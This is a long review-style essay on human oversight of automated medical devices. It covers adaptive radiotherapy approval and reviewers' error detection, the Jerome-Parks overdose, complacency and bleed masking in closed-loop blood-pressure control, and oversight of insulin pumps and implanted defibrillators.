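Online adaptation compresses decisions that used to take days into a few minutes, and often gives them to people who did not previously make them. *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (Wong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) examines what could go wrong, using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The team came from four centres that organise the work differently. Analysts using STPA start with a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, rather than going through the steps one by one as in a failure mode and effects analysis. For each control action, they then ask what would happen if someone omitted it, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too early or too late. STPA can therefore find hazards in which every part works and people still make the wrong decision. Wong and colleagues added an extension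 for how people decide.

They identified six key control actions for the staff who deliver the treatment, 18 ways in which those actions could be unsafe or inefficient, and 97 hazardous scenarios that could cause them to be so. Outlining or editing the organs and the target had the most scenarios, which fits what Guberina and colleagues measured, and positioning the patient had the fewest. Calling in support also creates hazards, with 12 scenarios arising from staff support in general and five more specific to whether the support was in the room or remote. These counts don't measure how often each scenario happens.

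Wong and colleagues conclude that a safe and efficient programme should need little or no support staff at the console, since every extra person needs coordinating. The people already there should instead learn to edit contours and choose the best plan, and to recognise the biases that affect those decisions.

A Boston hospital used a similar method but reached a rather different arrangement. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) listed 496 unsafe actions, most of them due to interactions between people and software rather than software failures. The most frequent causes were omission or distraction (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). Two therapists, a physicist, a dosimetrist and an oncologist staffed each adaptive session. After the analysis, the hospital added a team huddle before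 each session and a second physicist's review after it.

Both groups want better training, but they differ over whether to add people. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their additions reduced errors. Physicists did most of the analysis, which may explain why physics oversight came out as one of the two most useful remedies. Foote and colleagues say some of these measures may become unnecessary once adaptation is routine. The two groups may disagree mostly because their experience differs, since a new team needs the extra people, but for a practised team the work of coordinating them may outweigh the benefit.

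### Who may sign

The makers of current adaptive systems offer them as assistants that do not approve their own work. Guberina and colleagues write that, with these systems, qualified clinicians must approve the automatic outlines, and both a physician and a medical physicist must approve the new plan. How far this requirement binds a hospital depends on the country.

US states regulate accelerators, and their rules generally require a physician to sign a written order before treatment. Since 2020, Medicare has required only "general supervision" of most outpatient treatment in hospitals, which means the physician does not have to be on the premises. But this is a condition of payment, and it doesn't allow anyone else to approve a plan.

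In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 let the employer decide which registered health professionals may take responsibility for an exposure, and these can include radiographers. This allows the Royal Marsden's trained radiographers to treat on the MR Linac with no oncologist present. Germany is stricter, and physicians and medical physicists there must approve every adaptive plan, which Kalinauskaite and colleagues describe as time-consuming and demanding of staff.

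Some hospitals divide the work between radiographers and physicians. Malygina and colleagues describe one centre where radiographers check the outlines of the surrounding organs and physicians check only the target. At another, radiographers run the whole adaptive session for bladder cancer. They called a physician or physicist in 16% of sessions, and sessions were still 3.5 minutes shorter on average.

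The Essen experiment gives some reason to think that seniority matters less to safety than one might expect. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience left behind only about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the original error than beginners did. All the participants were physicians, though, so the comparison with trained radiographers has yet to be made. The 16% is also reassuring only to the extent that radiographers recognize when to call. They will call about an outline that looks odd, but most of the outlines in the Essen experiment looked plausible even though they were wrong.

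Remote approval has the same weakness, and it also leaves the doctor dependent on someone at the console for news of the patient. A doctor at another site can see the scan, the outlines and the dose, which is most of what they need to decide, but they won't know that the patient is in pain and about to shift unless someone tells them.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Reviewers have more time before an ordinary course of treatment, but they still miss many errors. Researchers measure this by planting errors in plans and counting how many the reviewers report.

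| Study | Reviewers and error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nealon and colleagues | Physicists, various errors | 68% |
| Nealon and colleagues | Same physicists, with a checklist | 88% |
| Nealon and colleagues | Trainee physicists, various errors | 53% |
| Nealon and colleagues | Other trainees, with a shorter checklist | 70% |
| Talcott and colleagues | Physicians in weekly meetings, problem plans | 55% |
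| Court and colleagues | Physicists, wrong prescription | 80% |
| Court and colleagues | Physicists, wrong margin | 60% |

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten automatically generated plans, five of them faulty. Without help, they were worst at noticing that the overall dose was too high or too low. Only a quarter of them noticed this without a checklist, and three-quarters did with one. The physicists used the checklist on their second batch of plans, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers also compared trainees with and without the checklist. They assigned it at random, which avoids that problem, but the difference was not statistically significant.

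The 55% comes from *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), in which Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty plans into the regular meetings where physicians review each other's cases. According to the 2023 review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, the time spent on a plan and its place in the meeting may have affected the result.

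Court and colleagues' experiment shows a kind of error that approval is badly suited to catching. They had software produce 20 prostate plans and entered the wrong margin (3 mm all round) for four of them. Five physicists reviewed the plans. Two never commented on margins. The other three caught all four errors, but they also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Only 22% of the plans flagged by the most suspicious physicist had the wrong margin. Half of the plans showed "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the on-screen structure name, but this made no difference.

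The wrong margins were hard for even careful reviewers to catch, because measuring a three-dimensional margin by hand is difficult and different planning programs draw the same margin slightly differently. More fundamentally, the margin defines the volume against which everyone judges the dose. Every faulty plan met its dose goals for the volume it had been built around, so reviewers could not have found the shortfall from the original dose figures. When the researchers measured the same plans against the correct margin, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

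Nealon and colleagues are reassured by earlier work in which physicists' review alone caught 63% of errors but all the checks together caught 97%. If *n* independent checks each catch a share *q* of errors, together they miss a share (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so three checks at 63% would miss only 5%. But the checks aren't independent if a doctor, a physicist and a radiographer all compare the dose with the same wrong margin, and the three of them then catch no more than one would.

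Sometimes a reviewer sees the error and approves anyway. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five therapists checked CT scans for faults. One pointed out every fault aloud and understood the danger, but got distracted and approved all the scans. In the next stage of the same test, none of the physicists reviewing the outlines noticed that slices of the scan were missing.

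Planted errors might be unusually hard or easy to find, so it helps to look at real ones. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* describes software that rechecked charts that four physicists had already checked by hand. It found errors that the physicists had let through in about 27% of one physicist's charts and 35 to 47% of the others'. The errors included gaps in an outline, and many may have been harmless.

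### An approved plan that did not reach the machine

In March 2005 Scott Jerome-Parks was having radiotherapy for tongue cancer at St Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan. His doctor wanted a revised plan that would spare his teeth, and approved one. A 2010 New York Times investigation found that the planning computer crashed repeatedly while the physicist was working on the revision, and did not save the instructions for the multileaf collimator. The rest of the plan went through. The machine then treated him with the collimator's leaves wide open, so the beam covered his neck and the base of his brain at full strength instead of being shaped to the tumour.

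He received about 13 Gy on each of three consecutive days, compared with about 2 Gy in a usual session. He died of his injuries in 2007.

The hospital normally tested a new plan on the machine before the first treatment, but the physicist ran this test after the third. It immediately showed that the collimator was open. If the test had been run a day earlier, the patient would have received 26 Gy instead of 39, and a test before the first treatment would have caught the error before it reached him. The console screen had also shown the leaf positions during every session. Unlike the operator of the Therac-25 at Tyler, the staff had the information and several minutes to act on it, but they did not notice the error.

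The fault lay in the copy of the revised plan that reached the machine, not in the doctor's approval. The revision may have been an excellent plan, and reading it more carefully would not have helped. A computer could have compared the copy with the approved plan in seconds, or blocked a treatment of this type from starting without any leaf positions, but neither check was in place.

After the Times's investigation, a safety report for the American Society for Radiation Oncology warned that undue pressure and "real-time changes to the treatment plan can lead to errors". It recommended a "forced time out" for checks, even if this delays treatment, according to Health Imaging's *ASTRO: IMRT safety needs improvement*. A day's delay would have mattered little for Jerome-Parks, whose course of treatment lasted weeks. In online adaptation, real-time changes are routine, and a time out gives the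 anatomy time to drift away from the plan. The check of the final data has to be automatic, or staff will have to fit it into the same few minutes as everything else.

### Beyond the reach of a signature

Some hazards remain however good the plan and however careful the reviewer:

- **Sensor faults.** The doctor approves a rule that moves the beam to wherever the target is. The machine moves it to wherever the sensor puts the target, so it can follow a misidentified marker without breaking any approved limit.
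- **Later motion.** A fixed plan covers movement only up to its margin. Tracking covers more, but it shifts the beam as a whole and cannot restore the planned arrangement when the target turns or the organs around it change shape.
- **Data corruption.** A signature applies to the plan on the reviewer's screen. Someone, or preferably some program, has to confirm that the machine holds the same one.
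- **Conditions outside the approved limits.** If the target moves further than the limit, the machine should pause, and the approval has nothing more to offer. The radiographer then has to decide whether to wait, reposition the patient, switch to a backup plan or send them home with part of the dose, so the team needs to have agreed beforehand who makes that decision and on what grounds.

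## Do people notice when an automated device is going wrong?

People often do not notice a fault, even when they have minutes to do so. In each of Scott Jerome-Parks's three radiotherapy sessions, the beam was unshaped. The console showed the positions of the leaves that should have shaped the beam throughout each session, but the staff missed them. A slow fault gives people time to act only if someone notices it, which depends more on attention than on speed.

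Automated control of anaesthesia and blood pressure helps separate the limit on how fast people react from the limit on whether they notice and understand a problem, because events unfold over minutes and anaesthetists can do the job by hand. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when blood pressure falls. A change in the infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, takes another three to five minutes to work. Half a second of reaction time makes little difference on that scale, but the anaesthetist still has to be looking at the right number and know what it means.

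### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem as it arose in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot cope. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it.

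Taking over from an automated device is harder than doing the routine work it replaced. Operators are left with the abnormal cases, which are the hardest, and have had little recent practice. Because they have not been controlling the process, they also have to work out its current state before they can do anything useful. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

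The argument fits anaesthesia better than tumour tracking, where there is no manual skill to lose. If an automatic pump stops working, the anaesthetist has to treat the patient manually, probably at a bad moment.

People become complacent when they believe a device is accurate, and monitor it less often or less carefully. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. This difference appeared only when they had other tasks to do as well. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines did well, but an anaesthetist rarely has just one task.

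Several other problems can stop a person from noticing a fault or understanding it:

- **Loss of situational awareness.** Someone who has not adjusted a drug for an hour may not know how the patient's needs have changed.
- **Mode confusion.** A sensor comes loose and the pump switches to a fixed rate, but the anaesthetist thinks it is still adjusting the dose.
- **Alarm fatigue.** People who hear many unimportant alarms respond to all of them more slowly, or not at all.

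A closed-loop device, which both measures and treats, can add to alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) distinguishes alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment. A closed-loop device can produce either kind, and monitors in intensive care may already sound every few minutes.

### How a steady blood pressure hides a bleed

The most troubling failure can happen without any fault in the device. Blood pressure is roughly the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels, so if a patient bleeds, flow and pressure both fall. A controller that targets only pressure responds by giving more norepinephrine, which raises the resistance. The pressure returns to normal and no alarm sounds, although the patient is still bleeding.

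This example uses round numbers. The patient starts with a flow of 5 litres a minute and a pressure of 80 mmHg. The bleed reduces the flow by 0.1 litres a minute every minute. The alarm sounds when pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and the drug can raise resistance by at most 56%.

| Minutes of bleeding | Blood flow (litres/min) | Pressure without controller | Extra resistance from the drug | Pressure with controller |
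|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 80 | 0% | 80 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 64, alarm | 25% | 80 |
| 18 | 3.2 | 51 | 56%, the maximum | 80 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 40 | 56% | 62, alarm |

The controller delays the alarm from about nine and a half minutes to 24 minutes. By then the patient has lost almost half of their blood flow, instead of a fifth. The controller meets its goal for 18 minutes, but this uses up its reserve, and the pressure then falls quickly.

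A real patient is more complicated because the body narrows its own vessels and speeds up the heart, and norepinephrine also squeezes blood back from the veins. The surgeon may see the blood, but some bleeding is hidden, and a delay in noticing it matters because the drug does not treat the cause. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* explains that the patient needs someone to control the bleeding quickly and then replace the lost fluid, and that too much of such a drug can damage the kidneys and heart.

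Anaesthetists who adjust the drug by hand can hide a bleed in the same way, but they know they have changed the dose. In a 2021 trial by Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, staff changed the norepinephrine rate by hand a median of 15 times per operation, while the controller changed it more than 1,000 times. A person who has just turned up the drug for the fourth time in ten minutes has a reason to ask why. The FDA warns that automation can remove both this cue and the alarm.

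### Automation against manual control

The machines are much better than people at holding a measurement such as blood pressure steady. Joosten and colleagues randomly assigned 38 patients having abdominal or orthopaedic surgery at a French hospital to automatic or manual control of their blood pressure, aiming in both groups to keep it within 10% of the patient's usual level. Patients spent a median of 1.2% of the operation below that range under automatic control and 21.5% under manual control. In a similar trial with 30 patients, *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021), the figures were 1.6% and 15.4%.

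*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined these with four other randomised trials, for a total of 215 patients. Automatic control kept blood pressure in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the time with low pressure by 18 points. There was no significant difference in complications, or in length of stay in any of the trials that reported it. Most of the trials were too small to detect anything but a very large difference, and several followed patients for only two to four hours.

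The six trials are also less independent than their number suggests. Three people developed the controller used in the 38-patient trial, and at least one of them is an author on each of the five trials behind the pooled pressure results. All three own part of a company that is developing such systems. Monitors recorded the pressures automatically, so the researchers' hopes are unlikely to have biased the measurements, but independent teams may not get such good results with their own staff.

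The oldest of the six trials shows why a better result on one measure may not mean a better outcome for patients. In 2008, doctors compared an automatic controller with their own judgement for weaning 39 patients with septic shock off norepinephrine. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that patients came off the drug after a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. But Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues report that the controller group spent a median of three of the first 28 days outside intensive care, compared with seven for the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that the controller helped.

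In anaesthesia, automatic controllers usually target the bispectral index, a score that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. The controller in *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion of propofol* adjusts both the anaesthetic propofol and the painkiller remifentanil to keep the index near 50, within a range of 40 to 60. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial with 180 patients in three Chinese hospitals, in which automatic control of propofol did better than manual control on a combined measure of accuracy and steadiness. Results in children are mixed. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (2024) describes an earlier trial with 42 children in which the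 controller kept the index in range for longer than manual control did, and another with 40 children having heart surgery in which the two methods performed similarly.

An automated device can work as intended while other measurements of the patient remain out of range. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025) tested automatic delivery of the painkiller during burn surgery. The bispectral index, a measure of how deeply unconscious a patient is, was in range for only 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the manual group, not a significant difference. In both groups, patients were too deeply unconscious for more than half the time.

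Masking did no visible harm in the 38-patient trial. Patients in the automatic group lost about twice as much blood, apparently by chance, yet they had better blood flow and needed over 40% less norepinephrine. By the end they also had less lactate in their blood, which suggests that their tissues were getting enough oxygen. But besides monitoring blood pressure, the system had a second program that tracked how much blood the heart pumped with each beat and advised the anaesthetist when to give fluid, so a bleed would have shown up there. An investigator supervised the computers throughout, in addition to the anaesthetist, an arrangement that Joosten and colleagues call impractical for widespread use.

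The controller in that trial never failed and nobody used the backup syringe, so the trial could not test whether a busy anaesthetist would have noticed a failure. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, describes the technology as still a research tool whose risks and benefits are uncertain.

### When clinicians receive wrong advice

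Researchers have measured misplaced trust more directly by giving clinicians wrong advice from a computer. The tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it is called automation bias.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with answers from ChatGPT that they could consult. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the answers to three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw unaltered answers, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so general warnings about its mistakes had not been enough to protect them.

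Experience helps people notice wrong advice, but not very much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All of them classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In the pathology experiment described earlier, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. The radiologists' errors were far more frequent, but the two figures measure different things, and the pathologists had recorded their own opinion before they saw the advice, which probably made it easier to hold on to.

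These results apply most directly to devices that propose something for a person to approve, such as the outlines in online adaptive radiotherapy, where doctors in Essen left most of the software's error in place. They apply less well to a pump or a tracking beam. A doctor reading a mammogram has a suggestion to accept or reject and a clear moment to do it, whereas a controller makes 1,000 changes in an operation without proposing any of them. The risk there is that no one looks at all. Parasuraman and colleagues tested something closer to this, but their volunteers were not clinicians and were monitoring an aircraft rather than a patient. The experiments with clinicians mostly tested how they respond to advice, so there is little direct evidence here on how well they monitor a device. Anaesthetists are probably not immune to complacency, but the size of the effect in an operating theatre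 could be quite different.

### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's argument also predicts that people will get worse at work that a machine does for them. The most discussed clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without the system, some in the three months before it was introduced and some in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

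A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres also became busier, and tired doctors find fewer adenomas. These other explanations are hard to dismiss because, when the doctors did use AI in the later period, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been higher. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI could show whether using AI weakens their unaided skill.

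The finding comes from a system that helps doctors see, which is a different skill from adjusting a drug. Automatic control is still uncommon, so few anaesthetists can have lost much of their skill at adjusting drugs. The risk may be greater for trainees, who could finish their training without ever having managed a patient's drugs by hand through a long operation. Felippe and colleagues see an advantage for less experienced staff, because a good controller lets them achieve results close to an expert's. An inexperienced anaesthetist can therefore do better in routine operations but worse when the controller hands over.

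### Helping people notice

The simplest remedy for masking is to show the device's actions as well as their results. In the worked example the pressure is flat for 18 minutes, but the drug dose rises from the start. An anaesthetist who looked at a graph of the dose beside the pressure could see the bleed at about the time the ordinary alarm would have sounded.

A saturation warning sounds, whether or not anyone is watching, when the device has been at its maximum output for longer than expected without reaching its target. In the example, the drug reaches its maximum at 18 minutes, six minutes before the pressure alarm. But the pressure is still on target then, so a warning that also requires a missed target would come less than six minutes before the alarm. A warning triggered by a 25% rise in the drug's effect would come at ten minutes, but it would also sound for many patients who are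 not bleeding.

Such warnings depend on accurate measurements. Felippe and colleagues describe an automatic system for caesarean sections that engineers tried to improve by making it respond to how fast blood pressure was changing. Its typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the finger-cuff readings were too noisy to give a reliable trend. An alarm based on the same trend would have the same weakness and could add to alarm fatigue. Measuring something else, such as the volume of blood pumped with each heartbeat, is more promising because it can distinguish bleeding from other causes of a rising dose.

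Training can reduce complacency if people experience failures first-hand. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 volunteers run a simulated process-control system with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The training did not eliminate complacency, and some volunteers still followed a wrong diagnosis. The FDA suggests similar practice sessions for closed-loop devices, in which trainees experience missed warnings, rare emergencies and their own over-reliance. This is probably better than a lecture, but a yearly session may not protect someone who sees the device work perfectly the rest of the year.

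Hospitals also need to know how long a takeover lasts. Felippe and colleagues report that studies of blood-pressure controllers often describe alarm handling and takeovers without timing them. They want researchers to report how often and why staff override the device, and how quickly staff respond to its alarms. They also recommend agreeing in advance on what should trigger a takeover. Takeovers aren't always rare. In one early trial, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because the blood-pressure monitor failed, mostly when patients shivered.

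The time people take to regain control from an automated system can vary widely. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car, without any emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*). An average would be a poor basis for a safety limit, because the limit has to protect the slowest people.

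Those drivers could see the road and were clearly asked to take over, whereas an anaesthetist whose patient is bleeding but has normal blood pressure gets no such request. A useful test would start a hidden bleed in a simulated patient and time how long someone takes to look for the bleeding, as well as how long they take to switch the pump to manual.

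## Who oversees insulin pumps, defibrillators and brain stimulators outside the clinic?

Patients oversee their own insulin pumps, with help from relatives and a clinic that reviews the records every few months. Nobody oversees a defibrillator's shock as it happens, since the patient may already be unconscious. Clinicians instead control it through settings they choose in advance. Clinicians also set the limits for brain stimulators, and patients can make small adjustments or suspend treatment.

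Insulin pumps, defibrillators and brain stimulators work for years with no professional nearby, and the conditions they treat can leave the patient confused, unconscious or having a seizure just when someone needs to make a decision.

| Device | How fast it acts | What the patient can do | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pump | Adjusts the dose every few minutes; the insulin acts for hours | Eat sugar, take extra insulin, turn the automation off | Review records and change settings |
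| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds to about a minute, depending on its settings | Usually nothing | Program when it may treat |
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | Sends a burst when brain activity crosses a threshold | Suspend treatment with a magnet | Set thresholds and daily limits, review recordings |
| Adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease | Adjusts throughout the day | Make limited adjustments | Set the highest and lowest strength |

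### Insulin that is already in the body

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump. More than a million people use one, according to *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025). The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm predicts future glucose levels, and the pump delivers a little more or less insulin until the next reading. Most commercial systems are "hybrid" closed loops, which adjust background insulin automatically but rely on the user to tell them about meals and exercise.

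Five minutes is plenty of time to read a screen. The more troublesome delay is in the insulin, which goes on lowering glucose for hours after the pump has delivered it. Pumps display an estimate of what is still active, called insulin on board. In a simple version, each dose *d*ᵢ, given at time *t*ᵢ, loses its effect in a straight line over four hours:

insulin on board at time *t* = Σ *d*ᵢ × (1 − (*t* − *t*ᵢ)/4)

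The sum covers doses from the last four hours. Suppose someone took 4 units for a meal two hours ago and the pump added 1 unit an hour ago. Half of the first dose and three-quarters of the second are still active, which makes 2.75 units. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 2 mmol/L and they have no food left to absorb, their glucose will fall by 5.5 mmol/L. A starting level of 9.0 mmol/L would drop to 3.5, below the usual lower limit of 3.9.

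Turning the pump off at that point would prevent further doses, but the 2.75 units would keep acting. Most pumps deliver only insulin, so the user has to counteract it by eating sugar.

When a pump stops delivering insulin, people have longer to respond. Pumps carry only fast-acting insulin, so about four hours after delivery stops, little is left in the body and glucose climbs. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, can follow. The wearer has hours to notice the failure, but may sleep through them if it happens at bedtime.

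### What the user can see and do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for setting out who oversees an AI system and how, with automated insulin delivery as one of its worked examples. It separates real-time oversight, which can change what the system is doing now, from systemic oversight, which changes its settings or software for the future. The patient provides real-time oversight, sometimes with a parent or school nurse. Clinicians and the manufacturers' engineers handle systemic oversight, usually at quarterly reviews or after an incident.

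A patient with an automated insulin pump can see their current glucose, its trend and predicted course, how much insulin is still active in their body, and a log of deliveries. They can also feel symptoms, such as shakiness or sweating, that a clinician can't see in the data. The patient makes the final decision, and can accept or override a suggested dose, change the target temporarily, check the sensor with a finger-prick test, or turn the automation off.

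An alert adult does well on the test for meaningful oversight, having the time, means and authority to act and most of the information. Their understanding is weaker. Gaube and colleagues assign the algorithm's inner workings, such as whether it has reached one of its limits, to the clinicians and engineers. A patient may see that the pump has stopped giving insulin but not know why.

The example is less convincing for overnight use. Gaube and colleagues call the patient's monitoring continuous but also note that the system often works while the user sleeps. A sleeping user relies entirely on an alarm to wake them. Lying on a sensor can make it read falsely low, so false alarms are likely at night and can lead to alarm fatigue.

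Low glucose also impairs thinking, and in severe cases it causes seizures or loss of consciousness. Gaube and colleagues expect users to consider their own cognitive capacity when they assess a risk, but a person whose glucose is falling fast may be unable to do that.

### Results with and without automation

People's glucose is still better with automation than without it. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Hybrid systems kept glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L for nearly five hours a day longer than an ordinary pump did, a gain of about 20 percentage points. For more advanced hybrids the gain was 24 points. Most of the trials were small and had some industry support, and the pattern of results suggested that less favourable trials may have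 gone unpublished (publication bias).

The same analysis found the evidence on time spent with low glucose very uncertain. This gap is serious because low glucose is the problem users are least able to deal with themselves. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a benefit in a six-month trial of 142 people whose glucose was already fairly well controlled. Those assigned to automation spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 3.9 mmol/L than those injecting insulin, or over an hour less a day. But people in the injection group could take part without a continuous glucose sensor, so the sensor and its alarms may explain some of the difference.

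*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that announcing meals is the most demanding routine task left to users, who often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the CLOSE-IT trial, which tested whether people could stop announcing meals. Adults announced meals to an open-source system for 12 weeks, then either continued or stopped for another 12 weeks. Glucose was in range 69% of the time for those who continued and 66% for those who stopped, a small enough difference to meet the trial's criterion for stopping to count as no worse. The results are preliminary, and one of the review's authors is affiliated with OpenAPS, the project behind the algorithm. No commercial system was cleared to work without meal announcements when the review appeared in January 2026.

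Lal and colleagues also list what the user still has to manage at each stage of automation. As automation increases, users no longer have to manage meals, then exercise and illness. They still have to deal with equipment failure at the final stage, even with a system they could "set-and-forget" for days. This is Bainbridge's problem again, because the patient has to take over as operator without recent practice.

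### When the sensor or the pump is wrong

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States. Some could give falsely low readings, a fault Abbott traced to one production line. The company had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* later placed the recall in the most serious class and reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Abbott describes the events as "potentially associated" with the fault, so the sensors may not have caused all of them.

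People who trust a falsely low glucose reading eat or skip insulin when their glucose is already normal or high. An automated pump would likewise withhold insulin. The official figures do not separate people who used automated pumps from those who made every decision themselves.

Both notices advise using a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading doesn't match how the person feels. That helps someone who feels unwell and suspects the sensor, but it is less useful when glucose has been slightly too high for days, because the symptoms can be vague and the sensor is what people check when they feel unwell.

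A fault in Tandem's Mobi insulin pump can cause it to falsely detect a blockage, sound an alarm and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the regulator's recall notice.

Suspending delivery does little harm if the tube really is blocked, since no insulin was getting through. If the tube is clear, the suspension cuts off the insulin, and only the user can restart delivery. A user who is awake may lose a few minutes of insulin, while one who sleeps through the alarm could lose a night's worth.

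Users have even less chance of catching some software errors. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in how the pump filled gaps in the sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL (about 14 mmol/L) at the start or end of a gap, the software could get the trend wrong and give too much or too little insulin. The recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps. Tandem phoned its customers and told them to turn the automation off at once. They could easily do this, but they needed the manufacturer to tell them it was necessary.

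### A shock that nobody can approve

An implanted defibrillator treats dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In the worst of these, ventricular fibrillation, the heart stops pumping effectively and the patient usually passes out within 10 to 20 seconds. The device responds in steps:

1. An electrode senses each heartbeat, and the device measures the time between beats.
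2. If the rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time, the device checks features such as the regularity of the beats and the shape of the signal, which help to distinguish a dangerous rhythm from a harmless one.
3. For some rhythms it first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which is often enough and does not hurt.
4. If the rhythm continues, the device charges a capacitor, which takes several seconds, and delivers a shock.

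Waiting for the patient's approval before a defibrillator gives a shock would be pointless, because a patient who needs one may be unable to answer. Patients are often awake when the device gives an inappropriate shock, in response to a harmless fast rhythm or electrical noise, but they have no button to refuse it. Holding a magnet over most models suspends detection, but this is mainly a tool for clinicians, and it also blocks any shock the patient needs.

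Clinicians therefore oversee the device when they program it, and one of their most important choices is how long it should wait before acting. MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three sets of settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Settings | When treatment could begin | Patients given inappropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute; 1 second at 200 or more | 20% |
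| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199; 12 seconds at 200–249; 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% |

The percentages include pacing as well as shocks. Many fast rhythms end on their own, so a device that waits has less to treat. Deaths were also about 55% lower with the high-rate settings than with the conventional ones. They were lower with the delayed settings too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

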